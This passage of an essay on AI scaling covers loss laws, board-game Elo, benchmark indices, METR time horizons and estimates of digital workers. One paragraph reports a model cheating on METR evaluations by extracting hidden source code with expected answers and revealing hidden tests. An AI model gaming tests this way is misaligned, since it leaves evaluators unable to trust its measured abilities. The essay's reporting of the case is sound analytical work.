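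| Reducible loss, Hoffmann's formula | 70 times lower |
| Total loss, Hoffmann's formula, starting from Gopher's compute | 12% lower |

In the last row, a trillion times more compute raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token (the geometric mean) from about 14% to 18%. That small rise may understate the improvement, because much of any text is either easy or impossible to predict, and the small part in between could include the next step of a proof. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor is a more meaningful measure, since even a small decrease in it might represent a large improvement in quality.

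The energy limit for conventional chips on Earth allows computing power to grow only about 70 million-fold from January 2026. If training compute grew by that much, the loss would fall by a factor of 2.5 under Kaplan's law, and the reducible loss would fall by a factor of 16 under Hoffmann's formula.

### Extrapolating over twelve orders of magnitude

The two laws describe much the same evidence. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published results and found that nearly all of them give an exponent of about 0.05 when researchers fit a power law without a floor. Larger exponents apply only to the reducible part of the loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plotted both laws together and found that their slopes are similar between roughly 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations but diverge strongly outside that range. A good fit over those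 four orders of magnitude can't show which law would hold over the twelve in a trillion-fold increase.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law would eventually fail. It implies that the amount of training text should grow slowly as computing power increases, but at some point the predicted loss becomes lower than that amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), so developers have already passed that point.

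In the most impressive published extrapolation, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Others have had less success with smaller gaps in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to small training runs to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute, and the predictions got worse as the gap widened. OpenAI could choose its small models to resemble the large one, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

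Small errors also grow when a trend is extrapolated this far. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted result of a trillion-fold rise in computing power is wrong by about a third. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line through their best results curves slightly, so extrapolating from small models gives different predictions than extrapolating from large ones. They did not account for this curve in their fits.

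Recent work also raises doubts about what the floor represents. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that learn to fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. Their exponents for dividing compute between parameters and text were similar to those of left-to-right models, but their floor was higher. If the floor measured only how unpredictable language is, it should not depend on the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments, with a slope that can differ under other conditions.

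The supply of text could also be a limit. If text grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a trillion times more compute requires a million times more text. Scaling up from Chinchilla, that means 1.4 × 10¹⁸ tokens, or about 10¹⁸ words. Eight billion people each speaking 16,000 words a day would take 21 years to say that much. The amount of text required is uncertain, because the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used give 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion tokens for a model with ten trillion parameters.

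Developers can train on the same text more than once, use text written by other models, or add pictures and video. But nearly all the evidence behind Hoffmann's formula comes from models trained on less than one full pass of their data, so the formula doesn't show how well these substitutes would work.

### From lower loss to new abilities

A lower loss matters to users only if it improves the model's work. Gopher and Chinchilla allow a fairly clean test of how much it does, though Chinchilla's developers also changed the training algorithm and the mixture of texts. Chinchilla's loss on ordinary web text was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer errors. On RACE-h, a reading-comprehension test, the error rate fell by more than a third, from 28.4% to 17.7%.

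The improvement was uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. A lower average loss therefore doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each token right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The score for whole answers therefore stays near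 zero and then jumps, even if accuracy per token improves steadily.

This explains how a smooth curve can produce a jump, but the jump can still be important. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so for some purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point about loss, comparing it to the growth of an economy, where a smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

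The dispute complicates a forecast of a trillion-fold rise in intelligence, because the same model can improve by a few per cent on one metric and several hundredfold on another. A jump on the second metric is also of little use in predicting the size of the next jump.

### Hex and chess

Researchers can measure the strength of programs that play a board game by having them play each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns entirely from games against itself. He varied the network size, the length of training and the board size, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved copies during training, which gave him 2,800 players, and they played about 700 million games.

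Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a 150-point lead means odds of about 2.4 to one. A player with twice its opponent's compute should therefore win 70% of games, or "roughly 2/3" as Jones puts it. He noticed that this resembles a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time.

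A constant Elo gain per doubling means that each doubling multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The table shows what different gains would amount to if they lasted for the forty doublings in a trillion-fold rise. (A draw counts as half a win.)

| Elo gain per doubling of compute | Expected score against an opponent with half the compute | Increase in the odds after forty doublings |
|---|---|---|
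| 150 (Hex, Jones's fit) | 70% | 10¹⁵ |
| 120 (the lottery) | 67% | 10¹² |
| 70 (chess programs in the past) | 60% | 10⁷ |
| 0 | 50% | None |

In Hex, the odds of winning rise faster than compute, so returns do not diminish by this measure. The ratings, however, rise only in proportion to the logarithm of compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same two ways of reading results from Connect Four and Pentago. The ratings might be distorted because the programs are so similar. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) checked this by rating AlphaZero programs only through games involving solvers, which work out the best moves exactly and then choose among moves with some randomness. As the networks grew, their ratings rose at almost the same rate as before.

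None of these games could show improvement across forty doublings of compute, because a program eventually plays perfectly. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones's best programs reached that level after about three hours of training on one gaming graphics card, and a trillion times more compute would not have made them any better. Each extra row and column raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. If that continued, a trillion-fold increase would extend perfect play from a 9 × 9 board to about 23 × 23, which is far larger than any board Jones tested.

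Chess programs may be close to the point where extra computing barely raises their scores. The usual experiment matches two copies of a program and gives one twice as much time per move. One set of results in *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, shows a gain of 144 points from the first doubling and 133 from the second. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote in March 2026 that doubling the speed used to bring about 70 points and now brings the top programs almost none. He gave no data, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if both copies now play well enough to draw nearly every game, since that leaves little room for extra computing to raise the score.

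### Computing spent on each answer

A chess program that thinks for longer uses more inference compute, and language models can do something similar by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Jones compared training compute with inference compute in the game Hex. With ten times more training compute, a program could play just as well using about a fifteenth of the search during play. This worked until the program was searching only a single position and the search could not be reduced further.

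When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with both training and inference compute, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, has pointed out that readers can easily mistake the straight line for steady returns. He found the same pattern in Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on difficult mathematics problems rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote.

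Developers teach models to reason at length through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He argues that the large gains so far were practical because this kind of training started with very little compute.

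In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he also compares inference with the original training on text, and takes Jones and Epoch AI to have found that 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. Jones's own figure, that a tenfold increase in training is worth a fifteenfold increase in search, implies that a hundredfold increase in training is worth only a 225-fold (15²) increase in search. Hex is also very different from mathematics problems in English, so the figure for language models could differ from both.

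Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's argument but argues that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. This fall comes from better methods and cheaper chips, which experiments on a fixed method leave out. It could make expensive reasoning affordable within a few years, even if each further step still took several times more compute than the last.

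Ord has since asked whether models gain as much from ten times more tokens as people gain from ten times longer to work. This would be a fairer standard than expecting performance to rise in proportion to compute, since a person who spends ten hours on a one-hour exam doesn't usually get ten times the marks.

### Altman's logarithm and Ord's twentieth power

In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He said these resources were chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.

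If he is right, a trillion-fold rise in computing power would not bring a trillion-fold rise in intelligence. Going from 10²⁶ operations to 10³⁸ would add only as much intelligence as going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ did. This gain can't be given as a percentage, because the percentage depends on the unit used to count compute. If we count operations, the logarithm rises from 26 to 38, an increase of 46%. If we count petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each), it rises from about 6 to about 18, so the same gain appears to triple the model's intelligence. Only differences on this scale are meaningful, as with degrees Celsius.

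Hex ratings fit Altman's statement well until play is perfect. The mathematics scores of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit it over the ranges in the charts, though no score can exceed 100%. Whether loss fits it depends on how intelligence is defined. Under Kaplan's law, each millionfold increase in compute halves the loss, so successive increases might take it from 4 to 2 and then from 2 to 1. The second drop is half as large as the first, but if intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of the loss, the two gains in intelligence are equal and Altman's statement is exactly right. We can't determine from the experiments whether to define it that way.

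Ord reads the same law much less favourably. In *The Scaling Paradox* he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. By this definition, the compute required rises with the twentieth power of accuracy, and a trillion times more compute makes a model four times as accurate. He told 80,000 Hours that after one more halving of the loss, a second would probably be "game over".

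Ord's calculation is correct for Kaplan's law, but the twentieth power depends on measuring total loss, which includes any part that no amount of compute could remove. Under Hoffmann's formula, halving only the reducible loss takes about 90 times more compute, rather than a million times more. Ord adds that Hoffmann's results look even worse than a power law because the curve flattens on a logarithmic chart. A fixed amount of irreducible loss would flatten the curve in this way even if the reducible loss kept falling at the same rate.

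Altman and Ord agree that steady progress on the usual measures takes exponentially growing resources. Ord expects the practical gains from adding compute to slow appreciably from 2027. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he says high-quality text is running out and reinforcement learning mainly helps with tasks whose answers are easy to check. He is neutral about whether the scaling laws for loss will continue to hold, and he accepts that new ways of using compute may take over as the old ones run out.

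The main disagreement is over how much the gains are worth. AI for Less Suffering quotes Altman's third observation, that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". Altman concludes from this that exponentially growing investment need not stop soon. Ord accepts that real-world effects may grow much faster than test scores, but he is sceptical of an OpenAI chart on which compute and revenue both roughly triple every year. If compute caused the revenue, revenue would have to grow in direct proportion to it, even as customers, prices and training methods changed. He thinks it more likely that rising revenue pays for the compute.

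The experiments don't settle this, because they measure loss, test scores and games won, none of which has a fixed price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a thousandfold rise in cost for a modest rise in ability might be a bargain if a $100,000 query solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

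## How released AI systems have improved as computing power grew

Scaling experiments hold the method fixed and change only the computing power. Developers of released AI systems use more computing power and also improve their methods, data and software, so the historical record shows the combined effect of these changes. But the record covers longer periods than the experiments, and in weather forecasting it includes a rise in computing power that may have approached a trillion-fold.

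### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on computing power used and performance achieved in five fields. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount to predicted performance.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Effect of ten times more computing power | Variation explained |
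|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

(The last column is the share of the differences in performance that the fitted line accounts for.)

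In all five fields, steady improvement took exponentially growing computing power. The reasons are fairly clear for chess and weather. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves. If each player had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would involve 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computing.

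The weather data come from NOAA, the US agency that produces the country's forecasts. Thompson and colleagues write that its computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, although the yearly growth rates they report, 48% and 51%, would give only 26 to 95 billion-fold. The records of forecast errors start later. The three-day temperature forecast was wrong by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. At the reported growth rates, NOAA's computing power rose roughly a hundred million-fold in those 45 years, while the error fell by about half. This improvement was still valuable, since forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to Americans by one estimate.

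The fitted line can't continue through another trillion-fold rise in computing power. The error would fall by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase, reach zero after about nine of the twelve increases, and then become negative. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the remaining error. It fits almost as well, accounting for 92% of the variation compared with the line's 94%, and gives an error of 1.1 °F after a trillion-fold rise.

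Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power caused the improvements. Engineers in these fields test whether more computing helps, for example by letting a weather model run for two hours instead of one, and they would be unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on supercomputers that made no difference. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades would fit the data about as well. Thompson and colleagues themselves credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

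Chess software has improved greatly. One study found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so on a far more powerful machine. Yet in a regression from a paper that cites this study, factors other than computing power explain only 12% of the variation in chess ratings. The regression probably attributes much of the programmers' contribution to hardware.

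The results for proteins and oil are weaker. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to work out how much computing power they used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or unreliable. They estimate that BP's success rate rises by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power and falls by 14 points a year as the easy wells run out. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so these estimates imply a gain of 228 points and a loss of 294 over that period, even though a success rate can only range from 0 to 100%.

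### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers test AI models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. A benchmark is useful only while models get some tasks right and others wrong. Early models score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks, and recent models score close to 100% on the easiest, so no single benchmark can track progress for long.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

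score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models were tested on both of the benchmarks involved.

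The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. They gave WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their expected WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%.

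The ECI uses the same method, but Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This makes the ECI an interval scale at best. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and compares it to IQ, where the model's assumptions determine the size of each interval. If that is right, a steady rise of 14 points a year doesn't show that capability itself is growing steadily.

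The ECI also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding information. Tests of mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented, and a model that excels in one narrow field may get a low ECI.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

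METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean, as people often assume, that a model works for two hours without help. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another, as in fixing a complicated program where each repair uncovers another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

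The 50% success rate also averages over tasks on which a model performs very differently. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on different scales

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's figures from January 2026 and Epoch's index both show that GPT-5 was better, but the size of the improvement depends on the measurement scale.

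| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |
| ECI | 125.8 | 150.0 | 1.19 |
| Capability before rescaling | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 |
| ECI minus 125 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 31 |

The last three rows contain the same information because each is a shifted or stretched version of the others, so a ratio of 1.19 is no more correct than a ratio of 31.

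The time horizon and the ECI don't really disagree about the two models. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation. Their formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, the rise in C from 1.60 to 2.65 makes the horizon 48 times longer, which is not far from METR's figure of 61. The ECI is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 can therefore look slow when reported as a 19% higher ECI score, or fast when reported as a 61-fold increase in the length of tasks the model can handle.

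Of these two figures, only the 61 is a meaningful ratio, because time has a true zero, but it compares task lengths, not intelligence. A builder who can manage a month-long project isn't 160 times as intelligent as one who can manage only an hour's work at a time. The figure also depends on METR's choice of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and 214 minutes on the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

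### The latest values

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is a third higher than GPT-4's score, though percentage differences may mean little on this scale.

Time horizons have become harder to measure because there are too few long test tasks. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports that its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that METR often has to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks because timing them is so expensive.

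Models also cheat more than they used to. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task and found ways to reveal the hidden tests in another. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

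METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand but plausible. Converting Astra's ECI back to the original scale and putting it into the 2025 formula gives a horizon of about 42 hours.

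At that pace, time horizons would grow a trillion-fold in 12 years, to tasks that would take a person about 20 billion years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person on a task even remotely that long, so the trend will stop being measurable long before then. Each doubling of the time horizon adds about 4.5 points on the ECI, so the same trillion-fold rise would only about double Astra's score, from 167 to about 345.

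### How much of the gain came from computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier in 2025. Yet GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting scores about 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a year of progress at the usual rate. Before rescaling to ECI points, the scores are 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.09 for GPT-4.5. If that is right about training compute, the gain must have come from something else, such as better methods, better data, or the extra inference compute that GPT-5 uses when it reasons before answering.

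To separate these causes across many models, Ho and colleagues used the formula

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute. The number k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better at the same compute. They first estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta trained four models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then used this k to work out b for other models and measured how fast it rose.

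The estimated contribution of better methods and data, b, rose by about 0.30 a year among the leading models. A developer could therefore match the previous year's capability with about a sixth of the training compute (e^(0.30/0.168) ≈ 6). Leading models improved by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods and data account for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest.

This split is very uncertain because it depends on k, which differs across the three LLaMA generations. Using the value from LLaMA 2, efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and using the value from LLaMA 3.1, about twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to between no improvement and fiftyfold. Better methods and data would then account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that a 2.7-fold rise in training compute adds 6.5 ECI points,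 a stronger effect than in any of the LLaMA generations, which average about four points.

The average k gives a rough estimate of what computing power could do alone. With the same methods and data, ten times more training compute would add about 9 ECI points and make the time horizon about four times longer. A trillion times more compute would make the time horizon about 27 million times longer, or between 200,000 and 700 million times longer with the other values of k. This calculation extends a pattern seen in twelve models, most of them small, over twelve orders of magnitude, so it would be surprising if it were right. Even measured by task length, which gives a generous estimate of growth, the estimated gain is well short of a trillion-fold.

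### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain is between the threefold and tenfold gains that Cunningham and colleagues considered. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also relates capability to training compute, but it separates improvements that the whole industry shared from those of particular developers. The shared improvements made training only 7.5 times more efficient over the entire study period. Differences between developers were larger, and one developer might need 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability.

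The study concludes that the most capable models have improved mainly through more training compute. Efficiency matters much more for weaker models, where the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Improved methods have therefore done more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to create new ones. If computing power grows more slowly, progress among the most capable models is also expected to slow, according to the study.

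GPT-5 gained a year's worth of capability with less training compute, which seems to conflict with the pattern across many models that capability rises with training compute. One comparison can't overturn that pattern, and training compute excludes the inference compute that reasoning models use. OpenAI may also have used more computing power for experiments while developing GPT-5, and that isn't counted as training compute for the final model.

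Even a precise figure for efficiency might not separate algorithms from compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolating from small experiments, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found with Chinchilla. Both changes help large models far more than small ones, so measured efficiency gains would have kept rising as developers bought more computing power, even without new inventions. The measured rate of progress can also look enormous or close to zero, depending on which older model is the baseline.

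The most recent evidence of acceleration is also hard to interpret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic redacted some key evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check which explanation fits better.

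### Do models improve at everything together?

If AI systems have something like general intelligence, a model that is good at mathematics should usually be good at other things too. Epoch AI checked this in January 2026 with 15 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, it ranked the models tested on both and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The typical correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

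The small gap between those figures suggests that most of what raises a score in one field also raises scores in others. But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, models score higher on almost any test than those released years earlier. Epoch's correlations would probably be lower among models released in the same month.

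Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one number per model captures most of the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker pattern picks out models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. In the essay's terms, the first pattern could be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability drives all the scores, or "contingent", meaning that developers happen to work on many skills at the same time. The Claude profile is slight evidence for "contingent", since Anthropic seems to have produced it on purpose.

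This distinction matters for a forecast to 2100 because, if one ability lies behind all the scores, the computing power that raises today's test scores should also improve performance on problems nobody has thought to test. If the scores only happen to rise together, progress could be slow wherever developers have no good way to train a model.

Recent models seem weaker where success is hard to check. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is probably that, as Ord noted, reinforcement learning mainly helps with tasks whose answers are easy to check.

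Even within OpenAI's own research, the success rates of its coding agents varied widely by task. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Naam uses the company's figures to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks 16 minutes long, and Google's figures put that length at nine minutes. Time horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or impossible. The people METR times are also new to each project, and someone who knows the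 code well can be up to ten times faster. Naam's 16-minute estimate already adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools, but the size of that adjustment is partly a guess.

A level 33 times lower wouldn't matter much over 74 years if it grew at the same rate, since a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though the levels were very different and the data were less reliable than for software. Naam believes that growth in OpenAI's actual work is also much slower than the benchmarks suggest, but his evidence covers only June to October 2026, which is too short to establish a trend.

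### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model's score can also change a great deal with no change in the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Players have to work out the rules by trying things, and they score well by using few moves. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is efficiency at acquiring new skills.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, ran it on the puzzles with its Standard *harness*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, keeps track of what has happened and carries out its choices. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed. With this harness, it needed on average about half as many moves per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've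 entered the AGI era*.

The size of this difference again depends on how it is measured. The higher score is 1.6 times the lower one, but the distance from a perfect score shrank by a factor of 373, from 37.3 points to 0.1. The gain required no additional training. Anyone plotting Astra's score against its training compute would have to choose one of the two results, and the choice would move the point by more than a third of the scale.

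The Standard harness is the same for every model, so it is better for comparing them. But people also work with notes and tools, and a harness that helps a model remember what it has tried may better show what the whole system can do. ARC Prize doesn't regard even the 99.9% score as proof of general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

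It is hard to put people and models on the same scale. Most people find ARC puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single index will misrank them on one of the two tests.

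## Counting machine intelligence by the human work it does

Some researchers measure machines in human workers, a unit that requires neither test scores nor synapse counts. A system that does as much work in a day as ten people would counts as ten *digital workers*. Working hours form a ratio scale, so "a trillion times more machine labour" has a clear meaning. The count still depends on which work the machine does, and more labour doesn't always produce more of what people want.

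### Seven million workers or a hundred thousand

Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could have deployed in the autumn of 2025 with its model GPT-5. It began with the number of tokens that GPT-5 processed each day, which it worked out in two ways:

- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models. At realistic speeds these perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
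- ChatGPT sent about four billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long, and other companies' programs used a quarter as many tokens again, the total was 20 trillion.

Combining these gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour workday comes to around 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

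But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to eight million tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined both approaches into a median estimate of seven million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

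Dividing the same chips' computing power by that of a brain gives a much smaller number. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁵ operations are enough to run about 100,000 brains for a day. That is 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of seven million, although Epoch AI describes it as around 500 times smaller. Part of the gap arises because the brain calculation runs each brain around the clock, while the token calculation gives each worker an eight-hour day. With eight-hour days in both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

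The rest of the gap comes from GPT-5 doing far less computing per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per token. GPT-5 performs 200 to 1,200 times fewer, but it uses 3 to 30 times as many tokens for the same job, which offsets part of this advantage.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 thinks more efficiently than a person, because the brain's 10¹⁵ operations also support seeing, walking and learning, while the count for GPT-5 includes only the software tasks it can finish. The 10¹⁵ estimate may also be a hundred times too high, in which case the brain method gives the larger count.

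### Counting by price

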